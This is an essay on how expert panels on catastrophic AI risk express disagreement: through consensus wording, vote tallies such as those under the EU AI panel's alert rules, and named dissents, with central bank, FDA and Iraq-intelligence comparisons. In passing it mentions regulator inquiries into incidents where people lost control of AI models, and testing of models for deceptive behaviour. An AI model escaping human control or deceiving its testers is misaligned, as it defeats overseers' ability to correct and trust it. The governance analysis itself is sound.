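A sentence such as "Some experts consider the risk negligible, while others consider it high" doesn't show how many experts hold each view. It would be true whether the field was evenly split or 95% of experts were on one side. Readers may assume an even split because the sentence gives each view the same space. The writers also choose which views to mention, and a view held by a handful of people can look as if half the profession holds it. Readers also can't tell what the panel's own members think, even if they all hold the same view.

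The IPCC has a partial remedy for consensus statements that don't show how opinion is divided. Under its 2010 guidance, authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement about it as low, medium or high. A rating such as "medium evidence, low agreement" is coarse, but it distinguishes a lopsided dispute from an even one without naming anyone. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to adopt similar calibrated language.

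### What the invented panel could sign

The table uses the invented panel of 20, whose estimates range from 0.1% to 50%, to show how much a single text can convey. It lists sentences that might appear in a draft and how many members could sign each one without contradicting their own estimate.

| Sentence in the draft | Members who could sign |
|---|---|
| AI could cause the catastrophe by 2100. | 20 |
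| The catastrophe is no more likely than not. | 20 |
| Experts disagree widely about how likely it is. | 20 |
| The catastrophe is less likely than not. | 18 |
| The chance is below 10%. | 16 |
| The chance is at least 1%. | 14 |
| The chance is at least 5%. | 9 |

Statements that every member can sign contain almost no information. Suppose the first draft reads "there is a substantial chance of catastrophe, around 5%". Eleven members object that the figure is too high and four that it is too low, so the group removes it. Members who put the risk at 0.1% then object to "substantial", and someone proposes "a catastrophe cannot be ruled out". Members who put it at 50% reply that this makes catastrophe sound as unlikely as an asteroid strike. Everyone finally accepts "advanced AI may lead to catastrophic outcomes", which is close to what the UN panel published.

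A minister now has to decide whether to fund a programme that would halve the risk. The programme would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.05 percentage points if the members who put the risk at 0.1% are right, and by 25 points, five hundred times as much, if those who put it at 50% are right. Twenty members who all believed 0.1%, or twenty who all believed 50%, could have signed the agreed sentence, so the minister can learn almost nothing from it about what this panel thinks.

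The 20 members could agree on more useful things if they did not try to agree on the overall probability. They might all accept that no known method guarantees an AI agent will follow instructions, or that outsiders cannot check most companies' safety tests. The UN report contains findings of both kinds. A minister could act on them without knowing whether the risk is 1% or 20%, if the action is cheap enough to be worthwhile either way. The vague sentence is a problem when the decision is expensive and depends on the size of the risk.

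### The case for a single text

The usual defence of consensus is that it gives a report authority. A government that dislikes a report will look for a dissenting member to quote, and a single agreed text leaves nobody to quote. The UN panel also has to address rival powers at once, and Ressa said at the launch that avoiding policy prescriptions made the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila". The case for consensus is strongest for findings that every member accepts and that some government would like to deny.

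The case for consensus-only statements is much weaker on contested findings, because vague wording gives a reluctant government as much room to avoid acting as a dissent would. A minister can accept that AI "may" lead to catastrophe and still do nothing. A consensus statement's authority also depends on governments believing that the members agreed on something of substance, which is harder to believe when two co-chairs issue a more alarming message on the same day. Whether readers trust an openly divided panel less is a separate, empirical question.

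The search for consensus can also draw attention away from the worst plausible outcomes. In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued that this had happened at the IPCC, where the search for agreement had directed attention to expected outcomes. Their main example was the IPCC's 2007 projection that sea level would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range excluded future rapid changes in ice-sheet flow, which scientists did not understand well enough to model. The IPCC stated the exclusion and added that it could not rule out a larger rise, but Oppenheimer and his co-authors worried that policymakers would remember the numbers and forget the caveat. They thought governments already had the consensus they needed on the basic science and now needed a fuller account of the uncertainty.

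Their point applies more strongly to catastrophic AI risk, because extreme views have the most influence on any average. On the invented panel, the mean estimate is about 8.5%. Without the four members at 20% and 50%, it falls to about 1.9%. A text that moves towards the centre leaves out those four members' views first. A consensus statement can also hide low estimates. Readers of "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" could not tell that six of the 20 members put the chance at one in a thousand, and they might end up more worried than most of the panel.

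Another argument for a single text is that it protects the members. Ressa said the panel had felt the pull of governments and of a field heavily funded by industry. A scientist whose government or employer can see their individual views may alter their stated opinion or keep quiet.

The Governing Council of the European Central Bank (ECB) sets interest rates for the euro area. It includes the heads of the national central banks, who are supposed to decide for the whole area. The ECB does not publish individual votes, partly because doing so would let politicians at home check whether these members had put their own country first. Since 2015 it has published accounts of the council's monetary policy meetings, which use phrases such as "some members" instead of names.

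The ECB's practice shows that keeping names secret is enough to protect a body's members, without pretending that they agree. A panel could publish the split on a question, or describe a minority view without attribution, and its members would be almost as safe as if it had published a single consensus text. In a small field, colleagues might still guess who held which view. Secrecy also does not always hold. The day after the council decided to restart its bond purchases in September 2019, the Dutch governor, Klaas Knot, published a statement calling the package disproportionate.

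Defenders of consensus also argue that it makes people deliberate, because a majority that needs everyone's signature has to answer the minority's objections instead of outvoting it. Juries provide some evidence for this. For *Inside the Jury* (1983), Reid Hastie, Steven Penrod and Nancy Pennington showed mock juries a filmed murder trial and gave them different rules for reaching a verdict. Juries that had to be unanimous talked longer and went through the evidence more thoroughly than juries that needed only eight or ten votes out of twelve.

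Unlike a jury, which must choose between verdicts, a panel can reach agreement by choosing vaguer words. If weeks of debate in FRI's adversarial collaboration barely brought estimates together, a deadline won't either, and members will spend their effort on the wording. The UN panel also had no unanimity rule. Its majority was under pressure because a member could refuse to sign and have the refusal stated at the end of the report. Such a threat can win concessions even if nobody carries it out.

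The last argument for consensus-only statements is that a finding is probably right if forty experts from different countries and disciplines all accept it. John Beatty and Alfred Moore rejected this reasoning in *Should We Aim for Consensus?* (2010), arguing that a group's conclusion gets its authority from the quality of the deliberation behind it, and that a minority the others cannot dismiss improves that deliberation. Demanding unanimity or near-unanimity worsens it by giving members a reason to play down their doubts.

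Beatty and Moore proposed "deliberative acceptance", in which members may agree to let a statement stand as the group's position even though some of them still think it wrong, as long as the group reports the disagreement accurately. Suppose 16 members of the invented panel want to write that the chance is below 10%. The other four argue against it, get a fair hearing, lose, and agree that the panel may say it. Readers have good reason to take the sentence seriously if they know all this. Without that information, they can't tell whether dissenting members were heard or there were none.

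Members of the UN panel let a text stand without each endorsing every point, but the panel has not published which points some of them doubted. Under deliberative acceptance, outsiders also can't easily tell whether a minority felt fairly heard or was tired, and the UN panel held more than 60 online meetings in about three months.

The absence of recorded dissent is evidence of agreement only if members could have recorded it. A panel that never publishes dissent will issue a single text whether 20 members agree or 11 do, so the text is no evidence of unanimity. If members have a known right to record an objection and none of them uses it, the single text is some evidence that they agree. The IPCC's procedures give its member governments this right. Governments must make every effort to reach consensus on a report, and if they fail, the differing views must be explained and, on request, recorded.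 Scientific differences go in the scientific document, and differences over policy or procedure go in the record of the session.

The IPCC's rule on recording objections is public, so when a report contains none, readers can infer that no government insisted on one. The UN panel gave its members a similar right, and according to Bengio none of them used it. But in explaining how the panel worked, its report describes the Madrid meeting and the online sessions and omits the sign-off. Governments that read only the report therefore cannot know that every member had the chance to object. The panel could have told them with one more sentence in the disclaimer.

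## Published vote tallies

A published vote tally shows how a panel's members split, which a single agreed text does not. Central banks are the usual model, since several publish how each member votes on interest rates.

### Why votes suit interest rates

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee has nine members and meets eight times a year to set the Bank's main interest rate. The Governor puts forward the proposal that seems most likely to win a majority, each member has one vote, and members in the minority state the rate they would have preferred. The Bank publishes the votes, with names, at the same time as the decision. At the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, a committee of up to twelve voters sets rates, and since 2002 the statement after each meeting has listed how each member voted.

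An interest rate decision suits a vote because the committee has to choose by a fixed date, and the existing rate continues if no change wins a majority. Members pick from a few options on one scale, usually a quarter of a percentage point apart, so a vote for a cut means the same thing to everyone. Most of the same people vote again about six weeks later, so outsiders can build up a record for each member and compare it with what happens to inflation and jobs.

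A vote count alone can mislead. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve voted 10 to 2 to cut its rate by a quarter of a percentage point. One dissenter, Stephen Miran, wanted a cut twice as large, and the other, Jeffrey Schmid, wanted no cut. Someone who knew only the count might have concluded that the two dissenters wanted the same thing.

In August 2025, four members of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee wanted a quarter-point cut, four wanted no change, and Alan Taylor wanted a half-point cut, so no option had a majority. In a second vote, Taylor backed the quarter-point cut, which passed 5 to 4. Both central banks publish members' preferred alternatives along with the count, which makes the count much more useful.

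### AI questions that a panel could vote on

Few questions about catastrophic AI risk are motions that a panel must decide by a set date and that later data will settle in time to be useful. "How likely is AI to cause human extinction by 2100?" meets none of these conditions. A panel can turn it into a motion only by adding a threshold, such as "at least 5%".

Questions about a single AI model are closer to a central bank's interest rate decision. A panel could vote on whether a company should release a model now or wait, whether a model has crossed a danger threshold set in advance, or whether to warn a regulator about it. Each is a yes-or-no question that someone needs answered, and the evidence is mostly about one system, so members who disagree about the long-run future of AI may still agree on the answer.

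Not all questions of this kind need a vote. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has the "high impact capabilities" that make it a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026), and whether a model exceeds that threshold can be settled by arithmetic. But the Commission can also decide that a model has equivalent capabilities or impact, based on factors such as its number of parameters and users. Experts could reasonably disagree about that, and the Commission could see from a count of their views how contestable its decision was.

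### The EU panel's rules

The EU's Scientific Panel has the clearest voting rules of the three panels on AI risk. Its most consequential vote is on whether to issue a qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office. The panel can issue one if it has reason to suspect that a general-purpose model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. An alert lets the Commission, acting through the AI Office, demand information from the company, evaluate the model and request changes. It can also lead the Commission to designate the model as a systemic risk, which gives the company further duties.

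The thresholds come from the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025). The panel has 60 members, so they work out as follows.

| Step | Members needed | Who decides what happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a hearing with outside parties | 3 | The chair, who may ask the panel's secretariat to organise it |
| Authorise a request for a company's documents or information | 20 (one third) | The AI Office, which may refuse |
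| Issue a qualified alert | 31 (simple majority) | The AI Office, which may act or close the alert |

The panel needs more votes for actions with greater consequences for the company, and the Commission gives those consequences as its reason for requiring a majority for alerts. The lower threshold for information requests also makes sense, because if a majority had to suspect a danger before the panel could ask for documents, the panel often couldn't get the evidence that might persuade a majority.

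An alert needs the support of a majority of the panel's members, not just of those voting. If 40 of the 60 members vote and split 30 to 10 in favor, the alert fails, because the 20 who stayed away in effect count as votes against. At that turnout, an alert needs 78% of the votes cast. Turnout could easily be that low in an emergency, when an alert would matter most, because the panel's experts are part-time and most have other jobs.

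Silence can also count as approval. The regulation requires the panel to adopt rules on voting, "including through silence procedure", but does not define the term. Under a silence procedure in the usual sense, a proposal passes unless someone objects by a deadline. Suppose the chair circulates a draft opinion, ten members approve it, and fifty never open the email. The opinion would pass, but an alert put to a vote with the same responses would fail, with ten of the 31 votes it needs.

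A silence procedure also produces no tally worth publishing, because "no objections" could mean that sixty members strongly support a proposal or that only ten do. The regulation does not specify whether silent members could ever count towards the required 31, and it lets the panel add more specific procedures for alerts in its own rules.

The regulation also limits who sees the evidence. If the AI Office grants an information request, only the rapporteur (the member leading the task) and the contributors, normally two, can see what the company hands over. An alert based on those documents would need at least 31 votes. The other 57 members would have to rely on whatever their three colleagues could tell them, so a vote of 45 to 15 might mostly reflect how far the panel trusts those three.

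#### What the public would learn

The regulation requires the panel's secretariat to publish members' names, CVs and declarations of interests, the panel's rules of procedure, the conclusions of hearings, and the panel's opinions and recommendations, unless publication would disclose trade secrets, other confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests. It does not require the secretariat to publish vote counts or minority opinions. The requirement may not cover alerts either, since the regulation does not specify whether an alert is an "opinion".

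The regulation does not forbid publishing tallies, and the panel could require it in its rules of procedure. But the panel needs its secretariat's agreement to adopt those rules, and the AI Office runs the secretariat jointly with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. The AI Office, which receives the panel's alerts, therefore has a say in how much outsiders learn about the votes on them. This is awkward because a published 32 to 28 vote would make it easier for the AI Office to close an alert, and a published 55 to 5 vote would make it harder.

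The panel must publish its rules, but the European Commission mentions none on its page about the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026. The AI Act's other advisory bodies approved rules that month. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Advisory Forum, which represents industry and civil society, adopted rules of procedure on 16 November, and that the AI Board of member states endorsed new ones two days later.

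There is no public sign of an alert either. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes a meeting on 23 November, the first in person, at which members were still discussing the scope of their initial work. It mentions no vote. By then the panel had contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic for information about recent incidents in which people lost control of models. The Office made these requests itself, and the published account gives no sign that the panel used its one-third rule. If the panel has most of its influence through such questions, a duty to publish tallies would reveal little about that influence.

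The strongest argument for publishing vote tallies is that outsiders otherwise can't tell a rejected alert from a model the panel never discussed. They could miss important news, such as a 30 to 30 vote on a dangerous model. When the Bank of England votes down a rate cut, by contrast, everyone can see that the rate has stayed the same and by how many votes.

If the panel published the tally of a failed alert vote, it would in effect be accusing a company of endangering the public even though the accusation had not won the required majority. Investors and journalists might treat the failed alert like one that had passed, and the company would have less chance to reply than in a formal procedure. The panel could reduce the harm by publishing the counts once a year without naming the models, which would still let outsiders see how often alerts fail and by how many votes.

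### The threshold decides the result

Suppose the invented panel of 20 votes on whether the risk of the catastrophe by 2100 is at least as high as some figure. The members' estimates range from 0.1% to 50%.

| Motion: the risk is at least... | For | Against | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14 | 6 | Carried |
| 5% | 9 | 11 | Lost |
| 20% | 4 | 16 | Lost |

The members hold the same views in both rows. A newspaper could truthfully report after the first vote that the experts had found a real risk of catastrophe by more than two to one, and after the second that they had rejected a 5% risk. Whoever drafts the motion can determine which story is reported, perhaps without meaning to, since 1% and 5% are both natural round numbers to use.

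The result of a vote among real researchers would also depend on the threshold. Among those who answered the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, a motion putting the risk at 10% or more would have narrowly passed, and one putting it at 25% or more would have lost by almost three to one.

A majority vote on a threshold also does not reflect how far members' estimates are from it. If one member raised their estimate of the risk from 5% to 50%, none of the three results would change, but if two members moved from 1% to 5%, a much smaller change, the second motion would pass 11 to 9. The result depends on where the middle of the panel lies, and the two middle members both say 1%.

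A vote tally can mislead a government. Suppose a safety programme is worth its cost if the risk is above 2%, and a minister asks the panel to vote on whether it is. The panel votes no, 11 to 9, so the minister drops the programme. But the average of the members' estimates is about 8.5%, more than four times the threshold. If the minister thinks each member is equally likely to be right, the decision should be based on the average, and the minister should have kept the programme.

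The minister might not think that. The two members at 50% account for well over half of the average, and a minister who believes they are badly mistaken will prefer to go with the majority. Either choice is defensible, but the minister needs to see more than the vote count to make an informed one.

Holding separate votes at thresholds of 1%, 5% and 20% would help a good deal, because the three counts together show that the panel has a large sceptical group and a small, very worried one. But the panel is then close to publishing its members' estimates, so it has less reason to hold a vote at all.

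### When the votes contradict each other

A panel's votes on related questions can contradict each other even if each member's own votes are consistent. Suppose the EU's 60 experts are considering an alert about a model, and all of them accept that an alert is justified only if the model has dangerous capabilities and the company's safeguards fail to contain them.

| Members | Model is dangerous | Safeguards fail | Issue an alert |
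|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Yes | No | No |
| 20 | No | Yes | No |
| 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Carried 40 to 20 | Carried 40 to 20 | Lost 20 to 40 |

Two thirds of a panel can think that a model is dangerous, and two thirds that its safeguards fail, while two thirds vote against the alert that follows from those two findings. Lawyers first noticed this pattern in courts with several judges, where it is called the "doctrinal paradox".

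A better voting rule would not remove the problem. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no rule can always produce a complete and consistent set of group judgements while accepting any consistent set of opinions from members, giving every member equal weight, and treating every proposition in the same way. A panel has to give up one of these conditions. In practice, it either votes on the conclusion and leaves the reasons unsettled, or votes on the reasons and lets the conclusion follow.

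The regulation requires a majority for the alert itself, so the panel votes on the conclusion. In this example the alert fails, and neither the AI Office nor the public would get a formal warning. Officials from the Office would probably know about the discussion because they help run the secretariat, but the public would not hear about it.

The voting method can greatly affect whether a panel issues an alert. If the model is dangerous and its safeguards fail, and each of 60 members independently has a 60% chance of judging each question correctly, only about 22 members (36%) would be expected to get both right and vote for the alert. The alert would reach 31 votes about 1% of the time. If the panel instead voted on the two questions separately and issued an alert whenever both received at least 31 votes, it would do so about 86% of the time.

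Separate votes would produce more false alarms. If the model were dangerous but the safeguards worked, they would lead to an unjustified alert about 4% of the time, while a single vote almost never would. The extra false alarms seem worth accepting when an alert leads only to further investigation by the AI Office. But the calculation makes separate votes look better than they are, because real experts read the same papers and talk to one another, so they tend to make the same mistakes. It would also be odd for a panel to send an alert that 40 of its 60 members thought unjustified, and some of them would surely object.

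The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) advisory panels on medical devices typically vote on whether a device is safe, whether it is effective, and whether its benefits outweigh its risks. In October 2014, one of these panels considered Watchman, an implant that closes off a part of the heart where clots can form. The members narrowly voted that they lacked reasonable assurance that it was effective, then narrowly voted that its benefits outweighed its risks. A member could hold both views by thinking, for instance, that uncertain benefits are good enough for patients who cannot safely take blood thinners. The separate votes showed the FDA which point the panel was unsure about, while a single vote on approval would have hidden it. The FDA approved the device the following year.

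An AI panel could do the same by publishing separate vote counts on the capabilities, the safeguards and the alert. In the example above, the AI Office could then see that members disagreed over whether the problem lay in the capabilities or the safeguards, and could ask for tests of both.

### Who chose the voters

A tally of 12 to 8 describes only the 20 people who voted. Readers will naturally take it to describe experts in general, and chance alone can make this inference wrong. Suppose the field splits 60 to 40 on some question and an official picks a panel of 20 at random. The panel's majority will hold the field's minority view about 13% of the time, the panel will tie about 12% of the time, and its majority will match the field's only about 75% of the time.

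Larger panels are less likely to have a majority for the field's minority view. If 60% of the field would support an alert, a random panel of 60 has about a 4% chance of a majority against it. But an alert needs 31 votes, so a tie also fails, which raises the chance of rejection to about 7%.

Governments don't choose their experts at random, and a larger panel doesn't reduce selection bias. If 40% of a field holds the minority view, and each of those experts is twice as likely to be appointed as each expert in the majority, about 57% of the panel will hold the minority view on average. A vote among 60 members chosen this way would be more likely to misrepresent the field's majority view than a vote among 20.

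The EU panel's selection rules leave plenty of room for this, mostly for reasons unrelated to opinions about AI risk. At least four fifths of members must come from the EU or three associated countries, and each of those countries should have at least one national on the panel if it has a suitable applicant and the panel can still cover the expertise it needs. Zenner (2025) writes in *Europe’s Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that member states pressed the Commission to include national quotas and could do so because the regulation needed their approval. Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, wanted the Commission to look instead for people who test advanced models independently of the companies that build them.

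The final list includes Marius Hobbhahn, who co-founded Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and at least one national of every EU country. The rules exclude anyone who works for a provider of AI systems or has a contract with one that could affect their independence. This avoids an obvious conflict of interest, but it also keeps out the people who know most about how the newest models behave. We don't know whether the exclusion makes the panel more or less worried than the field, since some of the loudest warnings of 2026 came from inside the companies.

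Publishing members' names with their votes would help readers account for who appointed them. When Miran voted for larger rate cuts than his colleagues, anyone could weigh his vote knowing that President Trump, who had been demanding lower rates, had appointed him a few weeks before his first vote. Readers can't do this with a tally of "31 to 29" that omits names. Members' published declarations of interests only partly make up for the missing names, because no one can match them to votes. However, publishing names may make some members less willing to dissent.

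### Voting in turn and voting at once

Members can also influence one another when they vote in turn. For years the FDA's advisory committees voted aloud, one member after another. If the first three members vote to approve a drug, a fourth with mild doubts might reason that three well-informed colleagues have probably seen something they missed, and vote yes. The fifth sees four votes in favour, though only three reflect an independent judgement, and has even more reason to vote yes. A committee with several doubters could reach a vote of 12 to 0 this way.

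The agency switched to simultaneous voting in the late 2000s because of this worry. Members now usually vote by pressing a button, and the results appear on a screen before each member says for the record how they voted and why.

The economists Melissa Newham and Rune Midjord used the change to estimate how much the old system had distorted votes. They concluded that about half of committee members would vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, and that around 9% of votes under the old system were herd votes. On a committee of 12, this is about one vote per ballot. One vote hardly matters when the result is 10 to 2, but it is enough to turn a tie into a 7 to 5 majority. The 9% figure depends on a statistical model of what members privately thought, which nobody can observe directly.

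Simultaneous voting keeps members from being influenced by seeing one another's votes, but it doesn't make them independent. They have usually spent the day listening to the same presentations and to one another's questions, and a confident specialist can sway the others well before anyone votes. Still, a panel like the EU's, which meets partly online, could adopt simultaneous voting at no cost with ordinary polling software. The EU regulation does not specify the order of voting, so the panel's own rules would also have to cover this.

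### Votes and counts inside companies

Private advisory boards have also voted on AI. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an outside AI ethics board that included law professors and people with policing experience. In spring 2022 the board voted 8 to 4 against a small pilot in which police would use drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later, after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones to stop school shootings. Nine board members resigned, and the company paused the project.

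The Axon board's vote had no legal force, but it let outsiders see that the company had gone against two thirds of its own advisers. If the board had issued an agreed statement about "serious concerns", Axon could have claimed that its new plan addressed them. Tallies also let outsiders check regulators. Audrey Zhang, Jason Schwartz and Joseph Ross could compare the FDA's decisions with its committees' advice because the committees had voted. They found that the agency went against the advice in 22% of the 376 voting meetings held from 2008 to 2015.

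The Axon vote count was also a poor guide to what the board would think of the next plan. Eight members had voted against the pilot but nine resigned, so at least one who resigned had not opposed it. The board had voted on a limited police trial, not on putting drones in schools, which was a much bigger step.

AI developers sometimes publish counts of their employees' opinions. Anthropic did this in the system card (a report on a model's abilities and risks) for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It asked 16 staff members whether the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher within three months if given better tools. None thought so, and Anthropic used the result as evidence that the model had not reached one of the danger thresholds in its safety policy.

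The tally of 0 out of 16 shows that the staff agreed on which side of a threshold the model fell, but not how widely they disagreed about what it could do for them. Their estimates of how much the model had increased their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. Anthropic also chose the respondents, wrote the question and had a model to release, so the tally is weaker evidence than the same result would be from an outside panel with access to the model.

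## Named dissents and minority reports

Named dissents and minority reports give members' reasons for disagreeing, which a vote count leaves out. The International AI Safety Report was the first of the three bodies to have a written procedure for dissent.

### The Safety Report's procedure

The UK government laid down the procedure in February 2024, and it has four steps.

1. The chair and the secretariat try to bring the members of the Expert Advisory Panel to a consensus on the report's content.
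2. If the panel has met and still cannot agree, the chair decides the disputed point.
3. The panel receives a near-final version of the report.
4. Members who still disagree may have their views noted in the report, in footnotes or an appendix.

Members record their dissents after the chair has decided, so nobody can delay the report by refusing to agree, and the chair doesn't have to weaken a sentence to get a member to sign. This suits a panel of government nominees, who can object in a footnote without changing the text. The UK government claims that neither industry nor government influenced the content of the 2025 report, which would be hard to believe if the nominees could bargain over the wording.

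But a chair who can always overrule the panel has less reason to take its objections seriously. One limitation of the process, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024), was that the British government had written the procedures alone and given the chair full editorial control.

The right to record a differing view also belongs only to the Expert Advisory Panel, not to the writers or senior advisers, some of whom disagree strongly with one another. In January 2025 the senior advisers included Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks AI could plausibly kill everyone, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who argues that AI is a "normal technology" that will change society over decades. The procedure allowed panel members, including an official from the Turkish Ministry of Industry and Technology, to add a footnote, but Hinton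 and Narayanan could not.

### The Irish objection

The procedure's one known use is in the May 2024 interim edition of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), which included a page headed "Differing views" with two entries. Both came from Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's representative and at the time a senior official at Science Foundation Ireland, the state research funder.

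In the first entry, Seoighe objected that the general tone was "excessively negative". He accepted that the text described the future of AI as undecided, but thought its language could suggest that humanity's outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers might therefore take the report less seriously. In the second, he asked for future editions to assess AI's effects on education, democratic processes and the information people rely on, and to cover the regulations that could limit the harm. He also called the lack of material on human rights assessments a significant omission.

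Neither entry disputes a finding. Seoighe did not claim that any risk was less likely than the report suggested or identify any passage as too negative. Readers cannot tell from his page whether panel members disagreed about the chance of losing control of AI.

The entries show that a dissenter can support the report as a whole. In a pre-publication interview in Business Post's *UK-led AI risk report will avoid ‘late scramble’ on safety*, Seoighe called the report crucial to avoiding a last-minute rush to regulate. Someone who saw only that one member had objected might have assumed that member opposed the project.

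It is less clear whose views the entries express. The page gives Seoighe's name with "Ireland" in brackets after it, and he later told Silicon Republic (*‘The stakes are high’*, 2025) that he had acted as a conduit for Ireland's AI experts. The objection could be his own, the experts' or the Irish government's. Because he signed it, a journalist could ask him whose view it was.

The interim report contains no reply to Seoighe. In a note that begins two pages before Seoighe's entries, Bengio writes that discussing risks in a balanced way was especially important to him. He lists improvements for the next edition, including more on the environment and unequal access to AI, but does not mention the report's tone or human rights. Readers get two opinions about whether the report was balanced, but no discussion of a specific passage that might help them decide.

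The objection was brief, but Pouget and colleagues quoted it when they criticised the report for covering only risks, although many countries care at least as much about AI's benefits. A vote count of 31 to 1 could not have supported that argument, because it would not have shown why the member disagreed.

### No recorded dissent since 2024

Neither of the two full reports published since then lists a "Differing views" section in its contents. A dissent could still be in a chapter footnote, which the procedure allows, but few policymakers would find it there.

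Contributors continued to disagree despite the lack of a dissent section. According to the UK government, they acknowledged in the January 2025 report, as they had in the interim edition, that they still disagreed on several questions. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that contributors differed on how fast capabilities would improve, how severe the risks might become and whether current safeguards would be adequate, but largely agreed on the core findings.

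The January 2025 report opened with a new sentence saying that in most applications AI helps people and organisations to be more effective. Seoighe had wanted this kind of change, although there is no evidence that his objection prompted it. In 2026 the writers moved away from his other request by narrowing the report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and leaving wider concerns, including human rights, to other assessments such as the UN panel's.

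The procedure's current status is unclear. It covered only the two versions of the first report, and the UK government was supposed to review it before any further edition came out. Between February 2024 and July 2025, the government recorded only one change to the procedure's web page, to the list of members. In October 2025 the page still stated that the report could note dissenting views. That month the government described the panel's role in a short update to the report as "technical feedback only", a phrase that also appears in the 2026 edition. A member who gives only technical feedback may still have the right to a footnote, but no published rule settles this for the 2026 report.

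A government can also express disagreement by leaving. An official of the US Department of Commerce sat on the panel for the January 2025 report. The United States did not back the 2026 edition, and the report does not explain why. A footnote by an American nominee would have given readers much more information about what the US government, or at least its expert, thought was wrong.

### What a signed dissent adds to a count

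Since November 2025, the minutes of the Bank of England's rate-setting committee have included a short statement by each of the nine members, under that member's name, explaining their vote. Earlier minutes summarised the arguments of groups of members who had voted the same way.

At the first meeting under the new format, the committee voted 5 to 4 to keep the interest rate at 4%. The Governor, Andrew Bailey, voted with the majority. He explained that he saw less danger from inflation than before but wanted more evidence that it was falling. In December he joined the four who had wanted a cut, and the committee lowered the rate to 3.75%, again by 5 to 4.

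Bailey's statement gave a condition for changing his mind, and readers could watch whether the data met it. From the November vote count alone, they could have taken him for a firm opponent of a rate cut. Members of an AI panel could likewise name the test result or incident that would change their view. This would be most useful for a member close to the dividing line, who may well be in the majority and would then be left out by a rule that lets only dissenters explain themselves.

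The European Food Safety Authority's founding law requires it to publish its expert panels' opinions, including any minority opinions. In 2010, one of these panels considered bisphenol A, a chemical used in food containers, and kept the existing safe daily limit of 50 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. One member dissented, arguing that some animal studies raised uncertainties the limit might not cover, and wanted the panel to make the limit temporary until better data arrived.

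In 2015 EFSA did make the limit temporary and cut it to 4 micrograms. In 2023 it cut the limit again, by a factor of 20,000. The European Medicines Agency disagreed with the 2023 cut, so this history doesn't prove that the dissenter was right about how dangerous the chemical is. But readers of the dissent could see in 2010 which evidence might be a problem, when the panel's conclusion alone would have suggested that the question was settled.

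A minority opinion can have legal consequences. In 2009 two members of another EFSA panel dissented from a joint opinion on genes that make some genetically modified plants resistant to antibiotics. They thought their colleagues had understated the possible harm to human health and the environment. The European Commission then authorised Amflora, a potato with such a gene, without sending its revised drafts back to the committees of member states. Hungary sued, and in 2013 the EU's General Court annulled the authorisation. The court reasoned that the committees might have voted differently on the new drafts, partly because EFSA's latest opinion expressed more uncertainty than earlier ones and had minority opinions attached.

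The European Medicines Agency has a similar practice for new drugs. Its main committee for human medicines tries to reach a consensus and otherwise decides by a majority of its members. Members who disagree can sign a "divergent position" that gives their reasons, and the agency publishes it with its assessment of the drug. They might write that a trial was too short to show a lasting benefit.

The agency's committee is a good precedent for the Safety Report because governments choose most of its members too. Each EU country nominates one, usually from its national medicines regulator, and EU law forbids governments to give members instructions that conflict with their tasks. These nominees sign dissents without anyone treating them as diplomatic incidents. But the committee has judged drugs for decades by criteria that all its members know, and few governments have a strong interest in one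 particular drug. Catastrophic AI risk has no such long-established criteria, and many governments have a strong interest in it.

A dissent can mislead readers about what the whole panel thinks. On the invented panel of 20, the two members who put the risk at 50% might write a forceful minority report, while the six who put it at 0.1% sign the main text without comment because they don't want to argue. Readers would learn that two members were far more worried than the text suggests, but not that six were far less worried. Publishing how many members gave each estimate alongside the dissent would correct this.

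### Iraq in 2002

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies gave their joint judgement on Iraq's weapons in a classified National Intelligence Estimate. Most of the agencies concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed, and the estimate recorded its dissent under the bureau's name. The bureau wrote that the activities it had detected did not "add up to a compelling case" that Iraq had a comprehensive programme to get nuclear weapons.

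The State Department's intelligence bureau explained its dissent in detail. Most agencies believed that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. The bureau thought they were probably for artillery rockets, and so did the Energy Department, whose laboratories employed the government's main centrifuge specialists. The bureau also called reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa highly dubious.

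That month the government published a much shorter unclassified paper based on the estimate. It left out the bureau's dissent on the nuclear programme and an Air Force intelligence objection to the claim that Iraq's small drones were probably meant to deliver biological weapons. The paper stated that "all intelligence experts agree that Iraq is seeking nuclear weapons". It also stated that most specialists thought the tubes were for enriching uranium, while "some" believed they were for conventional weapons. It did not mention that the latter group included the department with the most expertise on centrifuges.

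Congress authorised the use of force a week after the paper came out. The public did not see the State Department's dissent until July 2003, after the invasion. Inspectors later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2004 that the public paper had misrepresented the agencies' judgements by removing caveats.

A right to dissent does not help when everyone makes the same mistake. The State Department's bureau, which dissented on other judgements, accepted the judgement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. That was also wrong, and no agency dissented from it.

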